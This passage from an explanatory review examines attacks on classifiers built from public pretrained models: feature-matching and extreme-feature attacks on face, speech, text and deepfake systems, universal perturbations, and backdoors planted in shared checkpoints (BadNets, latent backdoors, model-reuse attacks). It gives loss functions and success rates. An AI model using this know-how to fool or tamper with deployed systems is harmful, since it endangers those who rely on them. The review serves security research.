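(F(x)ᵢ − 1000)² + 0.01 · Σ max(F(x)ₗ, 0)²

where the sum covers all the other features. Negative values cost nothing, because the network sets them to zero anyway. VGG-Face, the source model for faces that Wang and colleagues also used, has 4,096 features at this layer. An attacker can therefore prepare at most 4,096 such pictures, once, and try them on any classifier that someone builds by adding a new last layer to VGG-Face.

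Rezaei and Liu trained last layers for groups of 5 to 20 public figures and repeated most experiments 50 times with different groups. With five people, 87.8% of the pictures made the classifier recognise one of the five with at least 99% confidence. With 20 people, 79.2% did. The table compares the attack on five people with ZOO, a query-based attack from 2017, and with presenting photographs of strangers. The last column is for classifiers with an extra "unknown" class trained on other people's faces.

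| Attack | Queries to the derived model | Success at 99% confidence | Success with an "unknown" class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme feature | 1 | 87.8% | 78.2% |
| ZOO | about 0.8 to 1 million | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Photograph of a stranger | 1 | 12.6% | 0% |

The saving in queries is real, but it would be smaller now, because recent query-based attacks need far fewer queries than ZOO.

A single query is also enough only if the attacker can pass as anyone the system recognises, as at a door that opens to any employee. To be recognised as a particular person, the attacker may have to try many pictures. With five people in the system, it took 48 attempts on average to be recognised as each of them at least once, and with 20 people it took 413. When the researchers trained on unequal numbers of photographs, from 530 of George W. Bush to 39 of Alejandro Toledo, reaching all 20 took 2,836 attempts.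 People with few training photographs tended to have smaller weights, so few features led the model to choose them. A limit on failed attempts would therefore be much more effective at preventing the impersonation of a particular person than at securing a door that opens to any employee.

The same attack worked on speech. The source model recognised spoken digits, and the researchers retrained its last layers to recognise other commands. With five commands, the model classified 98.2% of the crafted inputs as one of them with at least 99% confidence. Raising the number of recordings per command from 50 to 2,000 improved accuracy from 77.6% to 92.0%, but the attack's success also rose slightly, from 95.0% to 97.8%. The researchers fed these inputs directly to the network as tables of sound frequencies and did not play them through a loudspeaker.

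A builder can easily detect the attack, as Rezaei and Liu showed. In ordinary face pictures the largest feature averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47.2, so a crafted value near 1,000 stands out. When they limited the largest feature to 50, the attack's success rate dropped to 0.0007%, and at 200 it was 0.27%. The same check would do little against feature matching, which tries to reproduce the features of a genuine picture. Rezaei and Liu's attack also sets no limit on how much it changes the starting image, which can be blank, and they did not test whether a person would notice something odd in the results. The attack is a greater threat to systems that no guard is watching.

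### Newer source models

Most of these experiments used networks designed between 2014 and 2016. Recent studies have applied the main idea to self-supervised encoders, which many builders now use as source models.

Lei and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces a change for any picture, instead of searching for each picture's change separately. They trained it to bring each picture's features close to those of one chosen target picture. They tested it on ten encoders, each trained on CIFAR-10 by a different self-supervised method, with classifiers for three ten-class picture datasets.

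When the derived model's task was CIFAR-10 itself, the average targeted success rate was above 99%, whichever pictures the attacker had used to train the generator. When the derived model sorted photographs of animals, a generator trained on CIFAR-10 succeeded 60.8% of the time on average, with a range from 21.2% to 98.3% depending on the encoder. A generator trained on the animal pictures themselves reached 97.7%. With ten classes, a random label would be right 10% of the time. The attacker therefore does not have to know the task, but the attack works much better with training pictures like the ones the derived model will see. The encoders were small by current standards.

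Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked larger models, including DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder from Meta. Their attack is untargeted and needs no target picture. It turns a picture's features away from where they started by minimising

cos(F(x′) − μ, F(s) − μ)

where μ is the average of the features over a sample of pictures and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The subtraction matters because the features of some encoders all point in roughly the same direction. The attack takes 50 steps with a budget of 8 brightness steps.

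The team froze DINOv2 and trained two heads on it, one to classify photographs and one to label every pixel. An attack computed on one head damaged that head's task the most but transferred poorly to the other. The attack on DINOv2's features disrupted both tasks with a single altered picture. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) also reports damage across several tasks, using a method that disturbs both the features and the attention mechanism, which these networks use to weigh the parts of a picture against one another.

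All the attacks on frozen layers so far assume that the attacker knows the source model. Wang and colleagues could often identify it with a few queries, and there is some evidence that an attack can work even if the attacker guesses wrong. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, altered pictures to fool a filter that rejects inputs unlike those a classifier was built for. They report that changes computed on CLIP, an encoder that links pictures with text, also worked against DINOv2. They point out that few organisations can afford to train such models, so many derived models depend on a handful of checkpoints.

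### Text classifiers

Text is harder to attack in this way because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) attacked classifiers built on GloVe, a public table that assigns 300 numbers to each word so that words with related meanings have similar numbers. They trained a small network on top of GloVe to read the words in order. The classifiers sorted news articles into real and fake, film reviews into positive and negative, and newsgroup messages by topic.

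The attacker first sends single words to the derived model and records how strongly each one indicates a class. The fake-news classifier's vocabulary has 43,000 words, too many to query, so the attacker queries 1,000 common ones and trains a substitute, called a shadow model, to predict the scores of the rest from their public GloVe vectors. To disguise a fake article as real, the attacker replaces the words that most strongly indicate "fake" with words that indicate "real", are the same part of speech, and have nearby GloVe vectors. This last stage needs no further queries, however many articles the attacker alters.

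On film reviews, changing at most 20% of the words reversed the label about 95% of the time. The fake-news experiments tested both a frozen GloVe table and one that the builder retrained with the rest of the classifier. The attacker could again replace up to 20% of the words, choosing each replacement from the 20 words nearest to the original.

| GloVe table | Accuracy of the shadow model | Real article labelled fake | Fake article labelled real |
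|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 89.3% | 75.3% | 54.1% |
| Retrained | 62.4% | 89.3% | 70.5% |

Retraining made the shadow model much worse, as expected when the public GloVe vectors no longer match the private ones. Yet the attack succeeded more often, the opposite of what happened with images. Pal and Tople explain that the attack exploits the classifier's reliance on particular words, not the GloVe vectors themselves. Another of their results supports this. Adding up the word scores alone classified 97.4% of articles correctly when the scores came from the retrained classifier, but only 85.8% when they came from the frozen one, so the retrained classifier seems to have relied even more on individual words.

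If so, the weakness came largely from the builder's own training data. The public layer helped the attacker by reducing the number of queries and supplying replacement words. Pal and Tople concluded that transfer learning makes text classifiers easier to fool, but they did not attack a comparable classifier trained from scratch. Instead, they compared their success rates with those other researchers had published for other models. One earlier attack on ordinary film-review classifiers had done equally well, at 97%, though with unlimited queries.

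Some of the altered texts probably also changed in meaning. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "unspeakable directing, unspeakable assassination". The paper reports no test with human readers. The newsgroup attacks allowed even looser substitutions, drawing replacements from as many as 300 nearby words. To get politics messages classified as recreation, they replaced 37% of the words on average. With six topics, the attack got politics messages classified as a chosen topic 75% of the time on average, but only 3% of the time when that topic was computers, because few political words have a neighbour related to computing. With 20 topics, the average was 41%.

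Replacing words did not work on a fake-news classifier built on BERT, a Google language model that interprets each word in context, but Pal and Tople found two other ways to fool it. One was to shorten real articles, which reduced the classifier's accuracy on them from about 90% to 12%. In the training data, 72% of the real articles but only 45% of the fake ones reached BERT's maximum length, so the classifier had learned to associate short articles with fake news. Because this weakness comes from the data, a classifier trained from scratch on the same articles could easily have it too.

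The other method, which is closer to feature matching, added sentences from one real article to 100 short fake articles that the classifier had caught. This moved their BERT features closer to those of the real article, and the classifier then caught only 61 of them. The builder had retrained BERT, but in such small steps that its features had hardly changed, so the public copy still approximated them well. Steps a thousand times larger would have changed the features more, but retraining that way also cut the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 70%.

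### How close the tests come to real use

Many of these classifiers had few classes. The face experiments used 5 to 65 people, but an employer or a police force might have thousands on file. Rezaei and Liu's attack and the newsgroup attack both became harder as the number of classes grew. Feature matching seems less affected, since it worked as well on 1,000 irises as on 65 faces.

In all the image-classifier experiments described so far, the researchers altered image files and gave them directly to the network, without using a camera. An attacker could do the same on a website that accepts uploads, and could submit altered text as it is. To fool a face scanner at a door, the attacker would have to print or wear the change, and differences in colour, lighting and angle would alter it again before it reached the classifier. There is reason to doubt that the targeted attack would survive this,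 because Wang and colleagues found that random changes to their altered face pictures often undid it.

Other experiments have fooled face recognition with physical objects. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes how Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames in 2016 and stuck them on real glasses. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a recogniser identified one man wearing such frames as the actress Milla Jovovich, and later frames by the same group fooled a recogniser based on VGG-Face. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) tested its FaceAdv method on volunteers in front of a camera. In a small trial against a VGG-Face extractor with a newly trained classifier, the system never recognised the wearer.

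These trials show that derived models with frozen layers can misclassify camera images, but the attackers had access to more than a public checkpoint. FaceAdv trains its pattern generator against the complete recogniser it is meant to fool. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) likewise gave the attacker full access to a ten-person classifier derived from VGG-Face, and computed changes confined to the area of a spectacle frame. An attacker with only the public checkpoint would need a pattern that still works when captured by a camera and also works on a last layer the attacker has never seen. None of these studies tested both conditions together.

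## Attack experiments on models whose layers were all retrained

In 2018, the evidence suggested that a builder could largely avoid these attacks by retraining every layer. Wang and colleagues attacked four classifiers, of which only the flower classifier had no frozen layers. Targeted attacks on it succeeded 1.1% of the time. The team left it out of their tests of defences and described fully fine-tuned models as generally resistant.

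Another experiment in the same paper, however, found almost no benefit from retraining every layer. PyTorch has a tutorial in which the reader retrains ResNet18, a small ImageNet classifier, to tell ants from bees. The team followed the tutorial twice and attacked both models with a DSSIM budget of 0.001, a third of what they had allowed for flowers. The targeted attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when only the last layer was new and 87.4% of the time when every layer had been retrained. If they tried 1,000 pairs of pictures, as in their main experiments, chance alone would often produce a gap that small.

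Wang and colleagues think the retraining had hardly changed the weights. It lasted 25 epochs, or passes through the training images, at a learning rate of 0.001, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The flower classifier was trained for 150 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. If the weights did hardly change, e in the drift bound would be close to zero, and features computed on the public copy would still be nearly right. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not report how far the weights or features moved in either model.

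The two classifiers also differ in their number of classes and their overlap with ImageNet. The ant and bee classifier has only two classes, so any wrong label is the target label, and its 87.4% is more fairly compared with the flower classifier's untargeted rate of 37.25%. ImageNet already has classes for ants and bees, so the source model could tell them apart before retraining, and its features didn't need to change much. The result proves that full fine-tuning can leave a model as exposed as freezing layers does, but it can't show which of the tutorial's settings was responsible.

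### Aiming at the layers that change least

Later researchers took retraining into account when designing attacks. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of each layer in three self-supervised models. The models were two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and ResNet101) and a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and weighs them against one another. In general, the weights moved least in the earliest layers and most in the last layers. Their explanation is that early layers respond to edges and textures, which almost any picture task needs, so training on a new task changes those layers little.

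Their attacker has the public weights and the ImageNet pictures used in pretraining, but knows nothing about the new task, its data or the retrained weights. The attacker prepares one pattern δ, a universal perturbation, that can be added to any picture. In the basic version δ is the solution to

maximise the average of ‖F₁(x + δ)‖² subject to max |δᵢ| ≤ 0.05

where F₁ is the output of the first layer and the average runs over ImageNet pictures. Brightness here goes from 0 to 1, so the limit is about 13 steps on the usual scale of 255, somewhat looser than the common 8.

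The pattern makes the first layer's outputs as large as possible, so the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Ban and Dong's attacker does not try to match a target picture, which avoids the difficulty Wang and colleagues had when they tried to do this at early layers. However, the attacker cannot control which wrong label the model outputs.

A new task's pictures may be darker, brighter or flatter in contrast than ImageNet's, and a pattern fitted only to ImageNet may work less well on them. The strongest version of the attack therefore adds a second term:

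maximise the average of ‖F₁(x + δ)‖² + λ · ‖F₁(n + δ)‖²

Here n is an image of random noise, drawn with a different average brightness and spread each time, and λ sets the weight given to the noise images.

Ban and Dong fine-tuned the source models for ten tasks, including recognizing car models, pets, food and house numbers, and compared their attack with eight versions of older attacks. The table gives the error rate under attack, averaged over the ten tasks.

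| Source model | Weakest older attack | Strongest older attack | Ban and Dong's strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 43.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| ResNet101 | 40.3% | 59.3% | 72.2% |
| Vision transformer | 22.6% | 77.7% | 95.3% |

These total error rates include pictures that the model would have misclassified without an attack. All the patterns kept to the same limit, and an attack is unlikely to make a model more accurate on average, so a model's ordinary error was probably no higher than its error under the older attacks. For the vision transformer, that means an ordinary error of at most 22.6%, so the newer attack probably added at least 73 percentage points. It probably added at least 34 points for ResNet50 and 32 for ResNet101.

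Error rates varied widely around these averages, both between tasks and between networks. On house numbers, the attack produced an error rate of 95.3% with ResNet50 but only 11.4% with ResNet101, although both networks had the same kind of pretraining. The results also slightly overstate the attack's success, because Ban and Dong tested each pattern at four stages of the search and reported the best result. An attacker who can't see the derived model's outputs couldn't tell which stage worked best.

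Their most useful test divided each network into five blocks and attacked one block at a time. On ImageNet, with the original model, attacks on the middle blocks worked best. On the fine-tuned models, attacks worked better the earlier the block. This would be expected if retraining protects the later layers and leaves the early ones mostly unchanged, though the change of task could also have contributed.

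The best layer to attack depends on the source model and is not always the first. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) tests an attack on vision transformers fine-tuned for ten tasks. The attack targets layer 1 of a model pretrained with MAE, which trains a model to fill in hidden parts of pictures. It targets layer 8 of 12 in two other models, one pretrained with labels and one with a self-supervised method called DINO. The paper suggests that older, label-trained models are weaker in their middle and deep layers and newer self-supervised ones in their shallow layers, but layer 8 for DINO doesn't fit that pattern well.

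*Downstream Transfer Attack* also compares the internal outputs of the public model and the fine-tuned one on the same pictures. The outputs were more alike for attacked pictures than for ordinary ones. If this holds generally, a builder who compares the two models on ordinary pictures will overestimate how much retraining has changed the model's response to an attack.

### Pushing the features further away

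An attack can also survive retraining by moving a picture's features so far that moderate drift in the model can't bring them back to the picture's original class. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) observed in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* that fine-tuning shifts the boundaries between classes. A picture pushed just outside its class in the source model may therefore be back inside it in the derived model.

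Their attacker has even less information than Ban and Dong's. The attacker has the public encoder but not the pictures it learned from, and must use some unrelated collection. A generator network produces one universal pattern, and training the generator minimises

L = L₁ + 5 · L₂ + L₃

- L₁ falls as the encoder's features for the altered picture x′ move away from its features for the original x.
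- L₂ is −‖H(x′) − H(x)‖, where H keeps only the fine detail of a picture, so it rewards changes to texture.
- L₃ is ‖x′ − x‖, which keeps the change small.

The texture term replaces the guidance that labels would normally give. An encoder outputs only features, and Zhou and colleagues found that even a large change in them may leave a picture in its original class. Neural networks depend heavily on texture, so altering it moves the picture out of that class more reliably.

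The attack was tested in two forms. One is a faint pattern over the whole picture, limited to 10 brightness steps, and the other is a visible patch covering 3% of the picture in the bottom right corner. The tests covered 14 types of self-supervised encoder, each in two versions, one pretrained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Averaged over four tasks and two collections of attacker's pictures, the faint pattern succeeded 61% to 88% of the time, depending on the encoder, and the patch 78% to 95%. A patch might also be easier to use in front of a camera, but the tests used only image files.

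Those figures are weak evidence about retrained models, because Zhou and colleagues treated full fine-tuning as a defence and tested it separately. For that test they retrained MoCo v2+ encoders, which had been among the harder ones to attack, on ten classes from each of four datasets. They report that the attack still performed very well, but they plotted the results without giving the numbers. The retraining was also short and used only a small amount of data, so it may not have changed the features much.

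Comparisons of the two universal attacks differ depending on who ran them. Zhou and colleagues tried Ban and Dong's strongest version on six ImageNet encoders, with the ten-class STL10 dataset as the new task. It succeeded 40% of the time on average, against 56% for their own faint pattern and 46% for an older universal attack that Ban and Dong had beaten easily. But the conditions were less favourable to Ban and Dong's method. Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker CIFAR-10 pictures instead of the original ImageNet ones and allowed a smaller change. They also appear to have left the encoders frozen, so the attack gained nothing from its focus on layers that survive retraining. Ban and Dong's figures are therefore the better guide to full fine-tuning, while Zhou and colleagues' comparison shows how much Ban and Dong's attack depends on having the original pictures. Researchers have since used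 both attacks to test defences, including the one in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024).

*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) works with the source model's final scores instead of its features. It proposes that each score of a fine-tuned model is roughly a weighted sum of the source model's scores. If so, a change to the input that badly disturbs the old scores should usually disturb the new ones too. But Wang and colleagues' attack on the source model's own labels hardly ever fooled even the fully retrained flower classifier. That result is hard to reconcile with the proposal, unless the changes in that test were too small to disturb the scores much.

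### Steering a retrained model to a chosen label

The universal attacks are all untargeted. In May 2026 Lei and colleagues presented their generator, which makes a separate change for each picture, as the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders that works without knowledge of the new task. The claim to be first is debatable, because Wang and colleagues' feature matching also needed only a target picture and did not use the derived model's list of classes. But the generator does save the attacker a separate search for every picture, and they tested it on several retrained encoders.

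They also tried replacing the generator with a single universal pattern. Against frozen encoders, this cut targeted success from nearly 100% to 35% with CIFAR-10 as the new task, and to 9% with photographs of animals. One pattern can disrupt many different pictures, but it can rarely push them all toward the same target.

To test the attack on retrained models, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders together with a new classifier for STL10. The attacker still computed everything on the public copies of the encoders. Each number in the table is an average over three datasets that the attacker might have used to train the generator.

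| Encoder type | Targeted success, frozen | Targeted success, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 100% | 99.99% |
| SimCLR | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| NNCLR | 99.93% | 99.23% |
| ReSSL | 99.64% | 84.26% |
| SwAV | 100% | 99.85% |
| VIbCReg | 100% | 100% |

Only ReSSL became noticeably harder to attack. The attack success rate against it still ranged from 70.7%, when the attacker had trained on CIFAR-10, to 97.1%, when the attacker had trained on animal photographs.

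These numbers are probably too high for retrained models in general. The fine-tuning test left out four of the ten encoder types that Lei and colleagues had attacked with frozen layers, and those were the four on which the attack had done worst with STL10. On one of them, W-MSE, it had averaged only 69%. The new task was also very close to the old one, since the encoders had learned from CIFAR-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with STL10. Lei and colleagues attribute the high success rates to the encoder's weights already being close to their final values and changing very little during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues gave nearly the same explanation for the ants and bees, but neither group measured the change. Lei and colleagues also don't report the learning rate or the length of the retraining.

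### Shared pretraining in deepfake detectors

An attacker who doubts that the public copy is close enough to the derived model can instead fine-tune the same checkpoint for a similar task and compute the attack on the resulting model. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested whether shared pretraining makes such attacks more likely to work.

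The researchers built 60 detectors that classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. The detectors cover every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of deepfake training pictures. The researchers fine-tuned all the layers of every detector for 51 epochs and kept the version that did best on held-out pictures. For each detector, they then altered 2,000 fake pictures to make it classify them as real, with a limit of 8 brightness steps, and tested the altered pictures on the other 59 detectors.

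The experiments used two attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. The second, called CW-EOT, looks for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of size and added noise. Both almost always fooled the detector they were computed on. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5%. These rates count only fakes that the target detector had caught before the attack, so its ordinary mistakes do not inflate them.

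Mamede and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining by holding everything else fixed. For example, they might take one network design trained on face swaps as the attacker's detector and another design trained on edited faces as the target. They then compared the attack's success when the two models had the same kind of pretraining with its success when they did not, and averaged the difference over all combinations. They did the same for the other characteristics.

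| What the two detectors share | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 points | 13.48 points |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 points | 21.25 points |
| Deepfake training pictures | 3.19 points | 19.03 points |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 points | 7.12 points |

The gains from shared pretraining are large compared with the average success rates and are unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are 7.6 to 11.2 points for AutoAttack and 16.4 to 26.1 points for CW-EOT. Leaving out any one network design or training set did not change which effects were largest. The main statistical weakness is that the team trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

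Mamede and colleagues reasonably conclude that fine-tuning does not erase the sensitivities a model acquires in pretraining. But two models can share a kind of pretraining without sharing a checkpoint. For example, a convolutional network and a transformer can both learn from ImageNet and have no weights in common. The pretraining figure is an average over 870 matched comparisons, and the two detectors had the same design, and so could have started from the same weights, in only 120 of them.

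Even if shared pretraining had raised success by the full 100 points in each of those 120 comparisons, the average would have risen by only 13.8 points (100 × 120 / 870). The gain under CW-EOT was 21.25 points, so at least 7 points must come from detectors with no copied weights in common. This supports the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that models trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns. The gain under AutoAttack is below 13.8 points, so copied weights could in principle explain all of it. The paper does not give a separate figure for detectors with the same design and the same pretraining, which would help settle the question. It also did not test attacks computed directly on the public checkpoint.

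Detectors can still be vulnerable when average attack success rates are low. An attacker who could try the altered pictures from all 59 other detectors, with both attacks, would have at least one version that worked for 96.4% of the fakes on average. The figure was still 64.5% after the team excluded every detector that shared the target's design or had seen the target's full set of manipulated training pictures. Both figures are upper limits, since an attacker would need feedback from the target to learn which version worked.

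A December 2025 study found that adversarial prompts transfer better to a fine-tuned generative language model when they are made on the public model it was fine-tuned from than when they are made on unrelated models.

### Learning rate, training length and distance between tasks

In theory, three of the builder's choices should affect how well an attack still works after retraining: the size of the training steps, the number of steps, and how much the new task requires the features to change. The experiments vary these together more often than separately, so the evidence for each is uneven.

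The evidence that the learning rate affects vulnerability is the most direct, but it comes from few comparisons. The ant and bee classifier was trained at a tenth of the flower classifier's rate and was much easier to fool. Pal and Tople's BERT classifier, retrained at a low rate, fits the same pattern. It lost accuracy when trained at a much higher rate, which shows why builders use low ones. There is no universal threshold for a safe rate, because the same rate can change the weights by very different amounts under different training algorithms.

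Longer training gives the features more time to change, but it doesn't necessarily make the model independent of its pretraining. The deepfake detectors were trained for up to 51 epochs, twice as many as the ant and bee classifier, and their pretraining still helped to predict which attacks would work. Part of that effect comes from similar data rather than copied weights, and more epochs at a low learning rate may do little to remove either. Epochs are also a crude measure of training length, because an epoch on a small dataset has fewer training steps than one on a large dataset.

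The results conflict on whether attacks work better when the original and new tasks are similar. Attacks worked well on the retrained ants and bees model, whose classes were already in ImageNet, and on the retrained STL10 model, whose task is close to CIFAR-10, as expected in theory. But Ban and Dong describe STL10 as the hardest of their ten tasks to attack, even though its pictures come from ImageNet, which their source models had trained on. House numbers look nothing like ImageNet photographs, and the attack's results on them ranged from one extreme to the other depending on the network.

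They measured success by total error, which may explain part of this. A model makes few ordinary mistakes on an easy task that resembles its pretraining, so its total error is lower even before the attack. Their attack also targets the first layer, which changes little whatever the new task is. Distance between tasks may therefore matter more for attacks such as feature matching, which depend on deep layers staying unchanged. Testing this guess would require retraining one checkpoint for near and distant tasks with the same settings and running both kinds of attack on every version.

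A builder has both the public model and the retrained one, so they can estimate the drift by running the same pictures through each and comparing the features, without relying on the learning rate or the number of epochs. Given what *Downstream Transfer Attack* found, the pictures should include some altered by an attack on the public model.

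## Experiments with public models that were tampered with before reuse

An attacker who tampers with a public model can choose which inputs cause mistakes, rather than search for inputs that the model already handles badly. They change the weights until the model misclassifies the chosen inputs, then publish it for others to build on. The inputs don't need a carefully computed change within a small perturbation budget, because something as simple as a sticker or a rare word can trigger the planted behaviour.

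The attacker loses control of the model once a builder downloads it. The builder chooses the new classes, the training data and the layers to retrain, and any of these choices might destroy the planted behaviour. Experiments therefore measure how often that behaviour still appears in the derived model, and whether the tampering lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs enough for the builder to notice.

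### Backdoors in frozen layers

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested this with traffic signs. They trained a network to sort American signs into three classes and to give a wrong label whenever a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, appeared on the sign. Then, acting as a developer unaware of the tampering, they froze the convolutional layers and trained three new final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five classes. The table compares the accuracy of each network with that of untampered ones.

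| Network | Clean signs | Signs with the square |
|---|---|---|
| American, honest | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| American, tampered | 86.4% | 1.3% |
| Swedish, from the honest network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish, from the tampered network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The square also reduced the untampered networks' accuracy, by 8.0 points on American signs and 2.5 on Swedish ones. Beyond these drops, the backdoor reduced accuracy by 77.1 points in the tampered American network and by 10.8 in the Swedish network fine-tuned from it. About a seventh of the effect therefore carried over, but this fraction is only a rough guide because the two tasks differ so much.

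Gu and colleagues found neurons in the last convolutional layer that respond only when the square is present, and these neurons still responded in the Swedish network. The builder had kept the part of the network that detects the square but discarded the layers that turned the detection into a wrong label. The new layers were trained on clean signs, which don't activate those neurons, so nothing in training pushed these layers toward any particular response when the neurons do activate.

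Amplifying the neurons made the backdoor stronger but reduced accuracy on clean signs. A twentyfold increase lowered accuracy to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on clean signs. The paper describes this as a 3% loss on clean signs, but by its reported figures the loss was 4.4 points relative to the untampered Swedish network and 6.6 points relative to the tampered one without amplification. A hundredfold increase lowered accuracy on clean signs to 59.4%, which might lead a builder to look for a better source model.

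*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a "latent backdoor", which survives the loss of the final layers because its trigger is tied to features instead of a label. The attacker picks a target that the public model doesn't recognise, such as the face of a particular employee. They then alter the weights so that any picture with a small patch in the corner produces nearly the same features as pictures of the target. The published model has no class for the target, so testing its labels can't reveal the backdoor. If a builder later adds the target as a class, the new last layer learns to associate those features with the target, and the patch then triggers the target's label.

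The attack relies on the same equality as feature matching, but the attacker does not have to search for a match for each picture. Instead, the attacker can tamper with the extractor so that the match holds approximately for every picture that carries the patch.

In their main tests, Yao and colleagues gave the attacker a few pictures of the target from the same collection that the builder used. The patch covered 4% of each picture. The attack succeeded if the derived model labelled a patched picture as the target.

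| New task | Target pictures | Success | Success with one target picture | Clean accuracy, tampered source | Clean accuracy, honest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| American traffic signs | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The clean accuracy columns refer to the tests with several target pictures. Yao and colleagues describe the two sets of models as comparably accurate, which is true of three tasks. On the face task, models built from the tampered source were 5.6 points less accurate. A builder might notice this difference if they had also tried the untampered model, but would otherwise have nothing to compare against.

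In the next experiments, the attacker had to collect target pictures independently of the builder. For traffic signs, the attacker photographed American stop signs with a phone. For irises, the attacker cropped the eyes from five headshots found online, while the builder trained on phone pictures of eight volunteers. For politicians' faces, the attacker used ten low-resolution headshots per person, while the builder used frames from videos of members of Congress. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on traffic signs, 90.8% on irises and 99.8% on politicians' faces. When the attacker had only one picture of the target, those rates fell to 67.1%, 77.1% and 90.0%.

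These tests are good evidence that the attacker doesn't need the builder's data. They are weaker evidence that the attack works through a camera, because the researchers describe no trial with a printed patch. The iris test also involved very few people.

The attacker has to guess which people the fine-tuned model will be trained to recognize. Planting backdoors for several people in one model makes a correct guess more likely, but the attack becomes less reliable as targets are added. In the politician test, success stayed close to 100% with up to three targets but fell to 60% with nine. The attacker also needs the builder to leave the altered layers frozen, and can encourage this in the instructions published with the model.

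Yao and colleagues tried four defences on the face classifier, and only one disrupted the backdoor without making the classifier much worse.

- Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small patch that would move every picture into one class. It can't check the source model, which has no class for the target. On the derived model, it produced a patch quite unlike the real trigger. Yao and colleagues think it fails because it searches for a link between the input and the final label, whereas the tampering ends at an intermediate layer.
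- Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least and then retrains the model. The attack began to weaken only after the removal of a quarter of the neurons, and the defence caused a heavy loss of accuracy. The paper gives that loss in two ways, once as a remaining accuracy below 11.5% and once as what appears to be a reduction of 11%.
- Blurring each picture damages the patch, but bringing the attack's success below 20% took so much blur that ordinary accuracy fell below 65%.
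- Retraining layers earlier than the one that held the backdoor, layer 14 of 16, reduced the attack's success to zero.

Retraining worked because it changed the features that the attacker had tied the patch to. The builder doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, so the safest option is to retrain all of them. But accuracy fell as the builder retrained more layers on the same data, as it did in Wang and colleagues' face experiment.

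### Tampering aimed at a single input

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, planted a weakness that needs no patch. They altered feature extractors so that derived models would misclassify one particular input, such as the attacker's own photograph. The attacker has that input and one example of the desired class, but doesn't know the builder's data or the rest of the derived model. The team changed a small share of the extractor's weights by small amounts, then fine-tuned the whole system on clean data. They tested 100 chosen inputs for each task.

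| Derived system | Source model | Success | Accuracy change, original task | Accuracy change, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three types of skin lesion | InceptionV3, trained on ImageNet | 98% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Spoken digits | Recogniser trained on other recordings of digits | 96% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 500 faces | VGG-Face | 97% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Two training runs on the same data can easily differ by this much, so a builder would have no reason to suspect tampering. An ordinary test set wouldn't contain the attacker's photograph either. For skin lesions, the attack's success rate levelled off at about 96% after 400 epochs of retraining.

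The team also tested a system that predicts a car's steering angle from three cameras, each with its own extractor. Tampering with one extractor raised the squared error on the chosen scene to 0.22, compared with an average of 0.018 for the untampered system. Altering all three extractors to react to the same scene raised the error to 0.67.

These results come from well-chosen settings. A threshold controls how many weights the attacker changes, and other thresholds gave success rates as low as 76% for skin lesions and 67% for faces. A real attacker would have to choose the threshold without seeing the derived model, although they could practice on a similar task. Success also depends somewhat on the builder's design. Adding a convolutional layer before the final layers of the skin-lesion system reduced success to 80%, and 73% of the tampered extractors worked with every design the team tried.

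When the attack worked on a chosen face or skin picture, it nearly always worked on noisy and blurred copies too. A new photograph of the same person, with different lighting and expression, would be a much harder test.

Ji and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the size of modern networks. In theory, even a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough, and experiments have shown that large networks can memorise entire training sets. A network with that much capacity can learn an exception for one input while behaving almost the same on others. Ji and colleagues tested this explanation by removing up to half of the filters in the face extractor. The attack's success was 28% higher on the full network than on the half-size one, and ordinary accuracy was 13.3% higher. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't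 confirm it, because the smaller networks were also worse at ordinary classification.

The attack works with many different classifiers because builders usually put a simple one, often a single layer, on top of the extractor. When the features move towards those of the class the attacker wants, the score of that class rises roughly in proportion, whatever data the builder used. A more complicated classifier might break this relation, but it would be hard to train on a small dataset.

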